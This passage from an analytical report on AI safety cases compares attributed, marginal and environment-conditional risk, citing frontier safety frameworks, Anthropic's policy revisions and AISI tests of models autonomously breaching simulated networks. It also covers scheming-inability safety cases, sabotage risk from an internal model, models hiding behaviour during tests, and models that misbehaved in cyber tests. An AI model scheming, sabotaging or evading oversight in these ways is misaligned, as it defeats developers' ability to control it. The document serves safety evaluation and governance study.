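Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object more generally that tests put only a lower bound on a model's abilities, since someone may later get the model to do more than its testers did. They want developers to estimate the total risk that their approach imposes on society, including from unanticipated dangers, and to stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. This would keep each developer responsible for its own model without relying on a list of tasks the model failed, but the estimate for unanticipated dangers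 would be little more than a guess.

### How far models have outgrown the cyber template

By 2026, developers of the leading models could no longer make the template's argument about cyberattacks, which set its pass mark at the level of an apprentice. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. It also took over a simulated company network through a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten. That version also solved the six longest tasks in AISI's narrower test suite on every attempt. Those tasks take human experts an estimated eight hours or more.

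In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulation with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

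AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right condition for testing inability. But no security team was watching the simulated network, and Thesis9 notes that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the result doesn't show whether the model could break into a well-defended company. The inability argument still doesn't hold, because it depended on the model failing. Testing on an unwatched network is useful for clearing a weak model, since one that fails there would probably fail against alert defenders too. When a model succeeds there, the reviewer has to consider its safeguards and the defences it would meet.

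### The position in law and company policy

In practice, the most common way to judge a model on its own is to use the capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. These thresholds apply to a model whether or not a rival's model has already reached them.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an even simpler test. If training a general-purpose model used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regulators presume that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties. Applying this threshold doesn't require studying attackers or competitors. However, it only triggers the duties and doesn't determine whether the model is safe. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the fixed threshold approximates a standard that changes as those models improve.

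Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) went further and promised an outcome, which was that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that unilateral promise. It describes the earlier aim as lowering the "absolute risk levels" of Anthropic's models regardless of what other developers did. "Absolute risk" here means attributed risk.

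The earlier commitment was always partly conditional. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily take the earlier commitment for a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The 2025 policy also required testing whether attackers could get much better help from the protected model than from "other available tools". As those tools improved, the same safeguards would have passed this test more easily.

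### A severe reference environment

*Safety Cases* limits the inability claim to "any realistic deployment setting", and someone has to decide what is realistic. The cyber template and Anthropic's 2025 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also rely heavily on assumptions about the world outside the model.

| Assumption | Goemans and colleagues, cyber example | Anthropic, 2025 weapons threshold |
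|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Technical skills, no security expertise | Basic science background, funding and up to a year |
| Access to the model | Tools, agent software and extra training, as the attacker requires | Full access, with safety training removed for tests |
| Comparison | People using only an internet search | Online resources as of 2023 |
| When to look again | When the threat landscape changes | After a fourfold rise in effective training compute, or six months of better techniques |

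Judging a model "on its own" means judging it in a reference environment, a deliberately pessimistic set of attackers, tools and time limits that every developer has to use. Similarly, car safety testers drive every model into the same barrier at the same speed, regardless of where its owner will drive. This approach fits the engineering definition of a safety case, which already ties safety to an environment. The reviewer can apply the verdict to the real world as long as the real world is milder in every way that matters.

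Computing budgets show how easily that condition can fail. On each task in its narrower suite, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text they process) so that it can compare results over time. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks, and expects models would do even better with more. A developer could honestly report that a model failed with the smaller budget, even though an attacker could succeed by paying for the larger one.

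The environment should also include other developers' models, because an attacker can combine them with the new one. If the environment were strictly fixed, the review would become too lenient as outside tools improved. Judging a model on its own can allow for this and remain a distinct position, because the reviewer never treats an outside tool as a substitute that makes the new model's help harmless. When a rival releases a better tool, the reviewer has to ask what an attacker could do with both, which can only make the verdict stricter. Anthropic's comparison with 2023 has the same effect, since a model released later cannot raise the level of help that counts as normal.

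Even if every verdict assumes some environment, defenders of judging a model on its own can argue that developers should not each describe the one they expect, because they would choose conditions in which their models look safe. Goemans and colleagues worry that commercial pressure will lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on. A developer that could also choose the attackers and defences would have many more ways to get the result it wanted. With one severe environment for everyone, reviewers can compare two models directly, and a mistake in the assumptions affects all developers alike.

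The common environment would still need regular revision. In 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. An outside body could publish a new version of the environment every few months, so that all developers would at least adopt the new assumptions at the same time.

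Pessimistic assumptions can lead reviewers to reject safe models. In World C, where outside defences are strong, the example model had an attributed risk of 0.06 points, which was low enough for use there. A reviewer who assumed the weaker defences of World A would put the risk at 0.8 points and reject the model. A pessimistic rule would be hardest on open-weight developers. Anthropic doubts that a model with published weights could pass its tests of safeguards, because users can probably train the safeguards away. An open-weight model with dangerous abilities would then almost always fail, even where attackers already had something just as useful.

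## The case for judging the difference a release makes

In World B, attackers can already download a model as capable as the new one. A reviewer who blocks the new model keeps total risk at 1.0% a year instead of 1.1%. Five out of six attacks that would have used it still happen by other means. People who favor judging marginal risk argue that the reviewer should weigh only the difference of 0.1 percentage points, because the decision cannot change the other 1.0%.

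Suppose the harmful event would kill 1,000 people. On average, approving the model would add one death a year, although six deaths a year would come about through it. If doctors using the model also saved three lives a year, approval would save two lives a year overall. A reviewer who set all six deaths against the three lives saved would block the model, and two more people would die each year.

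Doctors can download the open-weight model as easily as attackers can, so the benefits need to be measured against the same baseline as the harms. If doctors could have saved two of the three patients with the open-weight model, the new model saves only one more life, and the extra attacks cancel that out. A developer that measures harms against a baseline but counts benefits in full will find too many releases worthwhile.

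The argument also applies to safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will turn away some vaccine researchers. If every attacker it stops can switch to an unprotected model, the filter denies those researchers help without preventing any attacks. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic says filters also take a lot of work from staff in many departments, who build them into live products, keep running costs low, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests and decide which customers to exempt. He is unsure whether the protection was worth all this effort, some of which could have gone into other safety work.

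Marginal risk can be a stricter measure than attributed risk. If a rival responds to a release by rushing out a poorly tested model, any resulting harm counts toward the release's marginal risk because it would not have happened otherwise. Attributed risk omits this harm because it doesn't pass through the first developer's model.

Two developers can still use each other's releases as an excuse, as in the example of ten attackers who would succeed with either of two models. A regulator with power over both developers can instead block both models, which would stop all ten attacks. Marginal reasoning therefore leads the regulator to the right decision, but it gives neither developer a reason to withhold its model unless they can reach an agreement or someone can impose one.

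### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Regulators in other industries used marginal risk before AI developers did. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The name comes from the French for "globally at least as good".

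The idea gained support in AI during a debate over whether governments should restrict open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that research on misuse had not established how much risk these models add beyond that from older technology, such as search engines, and proposed six steps for assessing it.

For emails that trick office staff into installing malicious software, the assessor first identifies the threat, including who would send the emails and what they want. The assessor then estimates how much of this fraud happens without open models, since criminals have written such emails by hand for decades. The third step is to examine existing defences, such as spam filters and operating systems that block unknown programs. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the fraud worse. A more persuasive email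 may achieve little if the operating system still blocks the attachment. Finally, the assessor works out how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that earlier studies had covered different parts of this list, which helped explain why researchers disagreed. They also assessed two cases themselves, and judged that open models added little risk from automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same models to find and fix them. They judged the added risk of fake sexual images of real people to be substantial, because open image models had made the fakes much easier to produce and existing defences did little to stop them.

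The first verdict is out of date because models can now take over simulated company networks without human help. An assessor who repeated the steps today would have to revise both the estimate of what a new model can do and the estimate of what attackers can do without it. It isn't obvious which revision would matter more.

### What companies compare their models with

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked what open models add to older technology. Several AI companies have since written a different comparison into their frontier safety frameworks, looking at what their model adds to a competitor's. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found such comparisons, explicit or implied, in six of the 13 frameworks that existed in October 2025. The table gives the versions then in force.

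| Company and version | Compared with | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | Protect its model's weights less strictly |
| Meta, February 2025 | Every other route to the same catastrophe | Treat the model as below its critical threshold |
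| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Assign the model a lower capability level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Treat the model as below its threshold |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival past a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while pressing for regulation |

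OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a model. It may then lower its safeguards only if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. Outsiders can easily tell whether OpenAI has announced a change, but they would have more trouble checking its judgement about overall risk, especially without a definition of a meaningful rise.

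A company may not even be able to confirm this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections although it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Williams and colleagues point out that a company knows much less about a competitor's model than about its own. It may have to rely on published scores from tests it cannot compare with its own, and the competitor may keep some safeguards secret.

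Google DeepMind's clause applies to the security of a model's weights. The company may relax that security if an equally capable model is available to download, because a thief would then gain little by stealing the weights. The company also says that some safeguards do much less for society unless the whole industry adopts them. Its February 2025 version said that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September.

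Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and counts the model as critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". In the example of the ten attackers, neither developer's model would qualify, because the attackers could use the other one. Microsoft asks how much a model adds to the tools people already have, which it says include open-weight models. Amazon's wording could also cover other companies' models, though its only example of an existing tool is internet search.

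What the public learns depends on when a company compares its model with its rivals' models. OpenAI first classifies a model as dangerous and then considers what rivals have done, so the classification stands even if it later lowers its safeguards. Meta makes the comparison part of the classification. If Meta released a model shortly after a rival released an equally dangerous one, it could decide that its own model was not critical and would have no lowered safeguards to announce. OpenAI's order is therefore better for tracking total risk.

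Williams and colleagues object that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor's planes had killed more people. This is a good objection to careless comparisons, but a marginal risk standard would not excuse the airline either, because a second unsafe airline kills additional passengers. A rival's poor safeguards matter only when the people who would cause harm can switch between products. Attackers can often do this, unlike passengers in a crash.

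### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has changed its position more than once. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, contained a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, if a reckless developer seemed about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with the broader footnote about rivals close to passing a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own contribution to risk would be small in that case. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and make the case for regulation to the US government.

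Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, made the behaviour of other developers central to the policy. Anthropic described a collective action problem, in which each party would be better off if all held back but none gains by holding back alone. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

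The company therefore split its commitments into two lists. One contains what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. The lists are similar for AI that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, because Anthropic already has most of the recommended protections. They differ much more for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. For this second kind of AI, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument would also have to cover malicious insiders, including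 the chief executive.

Williams and Freund, also at GovAI, note that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights has moved from Anthropic's own commitments to the recommendations. Anthropic did not lower any of the safeguards it already had.

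The policy also contains checks on the use of marginal arguments. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. "Absolute" here means attributed risk, so under this rule the developer in World B would have to disclose the 0.6 points of risk attributed to its model as well as the 0.1 points that the release adds.

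Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the assessment needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to hold the company to its public mission, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

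These checks depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. The company decides whether industry-wide risk is high, and so whether the extra disclosures apply. The policy requires outside review only when a report both covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. Since April 2026, however, the trust has been able to request a review at any time. A marginal argument could therefore pass without an outside expert checking its claims about competitors.

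In July, Anthropic clarified that it would judge whether AI had dramatically accelerated AI research by the actual pace of progress, not by comparison with a hypothetical alternative. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while other problems slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed. It wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and steady progress gives little reason to expect that.

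### The dispute over the pause

Karnofsky regrets the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause alone if it could not keep risks acceptably low, but argues that keeping such a promise would have been a mistake.

Part of the argument is practical. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon need to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar. Some competitors were not far behind, and Karnofsky expected a pause to help them raise money and recruit staff while making Anthropic look alarmist.

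Karnofsky also does not trust anyone to define in advance when a company should pause unilaterally, though he thinks such a pause could be right in some future circumstances. Anthropic strengthened its protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that had promised to pause as soon as it could not rule out danger might have stopped long before it could persuade anyone else to.

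Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. Some recall employees comparing the policy to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Others say that people chose jobs partly because of the policy. Karnofsky replies that changes this large are normal for a new kind of policy, and has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. The footnote supports Karnofsky's view that the commitment always had an exception. But it does not excuse the company for giving the public the impression of a stronger commitment, since most people never read the footnote.

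Some critics also reject the idea that Anthropic must keep up to remain a careful influence. They argue that being careful depends on what a developer does, so one that matches the speed of the least careful company is no longer careful. This objection goes too far if Anthropic can keep up while maintaining better filters and publishing more about its risks. It is stronger when applied to decisions about speed. If Anthropic trains a more powerful model to avoid falling behind, its competitors have another reason to do the same, and an honest estimate of marginal risk would have to include their response.

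Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive on closer reading. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it will not honour. Their final judgement depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how its competitors respond.

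### Both kinds of risk in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models and safeguards together. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, uses "marginal" risk to mean the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It uses "absolute" risk in an unusual sense, to mean the total industry-wide risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

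This imagined world helps with the problem of the two developers and ten attackers. Each developer's marginal risk is zero, but if each had to assume that everyone released a model like its own, both would count ten attacks. However, this method would not measure the risk people actually face, which could be much higher than Anthropic's estimate if other developers have weaker safeguards.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low but highly uncertain. It rated the risks from sabotage by its own models and from known kinds of these weapons as "very low but not negligible". It concluded that the benefits to society of its continuing to develop AI outweighed the harms, because this kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates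 AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that section's conclusion.

Anthropic's August report covers the period up to July 15, 2026, and again assesses both absolute and marginal risk, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It later said it made the change because it had become less certain after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

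Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the fact that both quantities are included and credits the company with disclosing problems it could have kept quiet. But Mowshowitz found the arguments for low risk weaker than expected, and thinks "medium" might have been a better rating for misalignment. Mowshowitz also complains that the ratings have no strict definitions. This makes the two kinds of risk hard to compare, because a developer could call both the 0.6 points and the 0.1 points in World B "low", and readers would not learn that most of the risk would exist without the release.

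The August report also revealed a stronger model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and uses only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not plan to release it but is not slowing its development work broadly. Because the model is private, outside attackers cannot use it unless they steal it. But it could still sabotage work inside Anthropic, and another company's unsafe model would not make that sabotage any less harmful. The marginal risk of sabotage is therefore about as large as the attributed risk, and Anthropic cannot excuse it by comparing itself with competitors.

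### A hypothetical training delay

Marginal reasoning applies to a developer's pace as well as its releases. A leading developer might, for example, delay training its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as intended) while continuing its smaller-scale research.

Suppose also that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only three days, or about 7% of the six weeks. This is plausible if competitors keep training and the developer continues its own research. By this figure alone, the delay looks like a burdensome safeguard that changes almost nothing.

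However, the three-day figure measures only time, and the purpose of the delay is to make the next model safer. If total risk is 1.0% a year, postponing it by three days would avoid about 0.008 percentage points. If six weeks of security and alignment work lowered total risk by 0.1 percentage points for one year, the benefit would be about twelve times as large, and the three-day figure would not include it. The work might also achieve nothing. Finding out would require comparing the model's safeguards with those it would have had without the delay.

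An estimate of the direct effect also leaves out how other developers respond. If several of them delayed their own training, dangerous capabilities might arrive weeks later rather than days later. They might instead use the time to raise money and recruit staff, as Karnofsky expected if Anthropic paused. Williams and Freund thought a pause under the old policy could have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously and prompted others to act. A six-week delay is a weaker signal, but it sets the developer back less, so the company could more easily repeat it or offer to extend it if competitors joined in. Competitors' training schedules over the following months would give some evidence of their response, although it would be hard to tell whether a company had slowed down to follow the first developer or for its own reasons.

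## The case for judging a model in a stated operating environment

A drug pump that is safe on a hospital ward, where a nurse checks it every hour, may be dangerous in a patient's home. The pump is the same in both places, so tests of the pump alone cannot show whether it is safe. Safety engineers treat safety as a property of a system in use, including the people who operate it and the equipment around it. On this view, a safety case for an AI model holds only in the environment it describes.

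### What model-level assessments leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about AI safety make no sense without a specified context. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks a person into opening a dangerous link or file. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never receives. A developer could prevent the model from writing such emails only by preventing it from writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenders should work mainly where attacks arrive, with tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

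They allow a few exceptions, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to deliberate misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements on either side, since some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it.

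The phishing example fits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent that carries out the whole attack writes the email, builds the malicious file and sends both, so it has the information it needs to refuse. An attacker can still divide the work between several accounts or models so none of them handles the whole plan. Training a model to refuse therefore stops some attacks, but how many depends on what else attackers can use.

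Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about safety cases in particular in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* ("BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). They observe that frontier safety cases assess a model's capabilities without considering any specific deployment environment. This leaves out the more immediate harm that a general-purpose model can do once a company builds it into a product such as a clinical tool.

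One of their examples is software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers found that it would have made a sudden, large change to the dose of a blood pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who treated the same patients. They retrained the software with a penalty for sudden changes, which cut the figure to 8%. Nobody would have known to look for this danger without knowing what the software was for. But the software had only one use, so the example offers little guidance on how to assess a model with thousands of uses.

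Habli and colleagues concede that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight, are worrying in any context. They want developers to make sure models do not behave in these ways, and to assess the risk of harm as soon as they know where a model will be used. This leaves a substantial role for judging a model on its own.

Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, so the two papers are not independent. In that paper, Feakins and colleagues criticise the focus on the moment of deployment and want developers to show how they identified and reduced each danger during development. Engineers in other industries record this in a hazard log, a running list of dangers and the measures against them. Feakins and colleagues sketch how this might work for knowledge of weapons, which a model picks up from training data too vast for the developer to clean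 completely. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, finds that this sometimes fails, and adds further safety training. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users. A log like this would help if the environment changed, because reviewers could see which measures depended on the old one. But the sketch doesn't estimate the remaining risk, and a reviewer would need some estimate to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

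### The unclear scope of DeepMind's safety case

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro could not tell what "internal deployment" covered or what the case was for. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists 14 purposes the reviewers thought DeepMind might have had, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. DeepMind cited the case in its published summary of the model but called this approach exploratory in a later safety framework. The reviewers never established whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy.

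The main claim was also unclear. In DeepMind's diagram of the argument, the claim is that the model could not do severe harm where it was deployed, whatever its goals, but most of the paper is about a narrower claim concerning harm through scheming. A reader who saw only the diagram might think the case also covered people using the model to build weapons, which was outside its scope.

The reviewers mapped the system themselves to work out what DeepMind was assuring. They identified 11 components, including the people who assign and check work, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools and the safety monitors. DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model, but the other components can supply abilities that it appears to lack. For example, a model that cannot work out where it is running during a short test might learn this in deployment from a prompt, a stored file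 or a web search. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in deployment.

DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. During those months, its engineers would be trying to improve some of the abilities the argument assumed were missing, because an agent that understands its situation is more useful. The reviewers recommend that a developer state which events call for a new assessment, how it will collect evidence while the model is in use, and under what conditions the safety case stops applying.

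The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, which would be harsh if DeepMind meant the case only as research. They had little contact with the company, so some of the missing documents may exist. They attribute the gaps to the state of the whole field. Even for research, the unclear scope limits what other developers can learn from the case, because they cannot tell which deployments resemble the one it describes.

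### How to build a conditional case

A developer could avoid many of these problems with a conditional case, which specifies the deployment worlds in which its argument holds. Suppose a company wants to offer a model with strong hacking abilities as an online service. It would first list its assumptions, which might cover what other models attackers can use, how quickly hospitals install security updates, and whether anyone has stolen the model's weights. The list should include any assumption that could change the verdict if it were false.

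Some assumptions are easy to overlook because they concern the tests. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a red team that tries to defeat the controls around a model. The result depends partly on whether the team is allowed to adjust its attack after each failure. If real attackers can do this and the testers could not, the controls may be weaker than the test suggested.

The developer then groups the assumptions into a few worlds. Ten true-or-false assumptions produce 1,024 combinations, too many to argue about separately, but most lead to the same verdict. For each world, the developer argues about safety, names an observation that would show the world has changed, and commits to an action. The table shows this for the report's three example worlds, with invented observations and actions.

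| World | Argument about safety | Observation that would change the verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no comparable model exists | Release adds 0.8 points of risk, which is too much | Tests show that a downloadable model has caught up | Reconsider public release |
| B: attackers can download an equally capable model | Release adds only 0.1 points | A retest shows that the downloadable model fails the most dangerous tasks | Withdraw public access within a week |
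| C: outside defences are strong | Release adds only 0.05 points | Most hospitals take over a week to install urgent updates | Switch off help with hacking until updates speed up |

The developer needs to write down the numbers before release and decide who will check them. Once thousands of customers depend on the model, the developer's staff will have strong reasons to explain away a bad result.

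### Comparison with driverless vehicles

Manufacturers of driverless vehicles already specify an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which they intend a vehicle to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes using the same idea for general-purpose AI. Khlaaf points out that a car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

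In June 2026, a UN body adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must provide structured evidence that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and must monitor the systems' performance on the road. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, says manufacturers must also use what they learn from monitoring to refine their understanding of the hazards. A meeting report on the website GlobalAutoRegs says the rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

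An operational design domain can include permissions as well as physical conditions. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI agents, gives the example of a robot that is able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but is forbidden to by hospital policy at certain hours. If the robot crosses during those hours, none of the later safety guarantees apply. A bank could similarly let an AI agent read customers' accounts but not move money.

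Misuse is harder to handle in this way. A car's sensors can detect heavy rain, and the car can slow down or pull over. But an attacker takes a model outside its intended domain on purpose and tries to hide it, perhaps by posing as a security researcher. Most of the conditions that matter to the car are also on the road in front of it, whereas a model cannot directly detect that a rival has released something more powerful or that hospitals have become slower to install updates, so its developer has to watch for such changes.

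### Dynamic safety cases

Engineers use dynamic safety cases to keep an argument up to date while a system is running. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes a static part, which contains the argument and the barriers against each accident, and a dynamic part, which contains measurements. Engineers give each measurement a threshold and link it to the claim it tests.

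Their example is an aircraft that steers itself on the ground and might run off the side of the runway. The barriers against this include a backup controller and emergency braking. If the approved limit is one such accident in a million taxi operations, engineers can work out how often each barrier may fail, then count the failures in service. When a barrier fails more often than allowed, they revise their estimate of the risk, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

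Denney and Pai mainly want to catch "practical drift", in which operators gradually use up a system's safety margins. In clear, dry weather, an airport might let aircraft stray further from the centreline so that they clear the runway sooner. If nothing goes wrong, it might relax another limit. The real risk can exceed the approved level even though no accident has occurred. An AI developer could drift in the same way by loosening a filter whenever customers complain about blocked requests.

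*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) examines UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. The standard requires manufacturers to use measurements that give early warning, such as how often a vehicle's emergency systems activate unexpectedly, as well as data on accidents and other past events. Depending on the results, a company might lower its vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain areas or ground the whole fleet.

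Ratiu and colleagues also describe how monitoring can fail. A safety claim may be false even when every measurement looks fine, or a warning may come too late. They suggest checking for losses that occurred without earlier warning, since these would show that the measurements are inadequate.

That check would be little help against AI catastrophes, because it works only after a loss. At a total risk of 0.5% a year, the average wait for a catastrophe would be 200 years. A developer would have to rely on early signs, such as how often outside testers get past its filters, how many accounts it bans for planning attacks, and how well rival models score on dangerous tasks. These are worth tracking, but nobody knows how well they predict a catastrophe.

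Updates also take time. Six people spent about a day a week on the DeepMind review for three months, nearly as long as the four months DeepMind expected its argument to hold. Buhl and colleagues call for more research on when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment. A practical compromise might be to update measurements automatically and repeat the full review only when a measurement crosses its threshold.

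### Decision rules for an uncertain world

A reviewer may not know which world a model will enter. One solution is to give each world a probability and calculate the expected marginal risk. With weights of 20% on World A, 60% on World B and 20% on World C, the calculation is:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.23 points

This is over the marginal limit of 0.2 points, so the reviewer rejects the release. With weights of 10%, 70% and 20%, the expected marginal risk is 0.16 points, so the reviewer allows it. If the weight on World C stays at 20%, the verdict changes when the weight on World A reaches about 16%. Few reviewers could explain why they chose 15% rather than 17%, and a developer that wanted approval would have a reason to argue for 15%.

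A worst-case rule avoids this dispute because only the most dangerous plausible world counts. Under a conditional permission, the developer may release the model in Worlds B and C but must withdraw it if the true world turns out to be A.

| Rule | Weights of 20%, 60% and 20% | Weights of 10%, 70% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected marginal risk | 0.23 points: reject | 0.16 points: allow |
| Worst case | 0.8 points: reject | 0.8 points: reject |
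| Conditional permission | Allow in B and C, withdraw if A | Allow in B and C, withdraw if A |

The reviewer still needs good evidence at the start that the model is entering World B or C. For World B, this could mean giving the downloadable model the same tests as the new one. Those tests could be wrong, so the developer also needs a plan to withdraw the new model.

The value of that plan depends on how quickly the developer can carry it out. If the risk is spread evenly over the year and withdrawal ends it completely, withdrawing the model after three months in World A cuts the risk added by the release there from 0.8 points to 0.2. With the first set of weights, the expected marginal risk falls from 0.23 to 0.11 points, well within the limit. Even a reviewer who judges by the worst case could accept the release, though only barely. Without the withdrawal, that reviewer and one who judges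 by expected risk would both reject it, so a credible promise to act within three months could matter more than the exact weights.

These figures are optimistic because attackers might strike soon after release, before the developer notices its mistake. They could also keep using what they had learned from the model after it was withdrawn.

Regulators who grant conditional permission must still decide which kind of risk to limit. A regulator that limited attributed risk to 0.5 points would allow the release only in World C, even if it agreed with the developer on every fact about the environment.

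### Open-ended use and permanent releases

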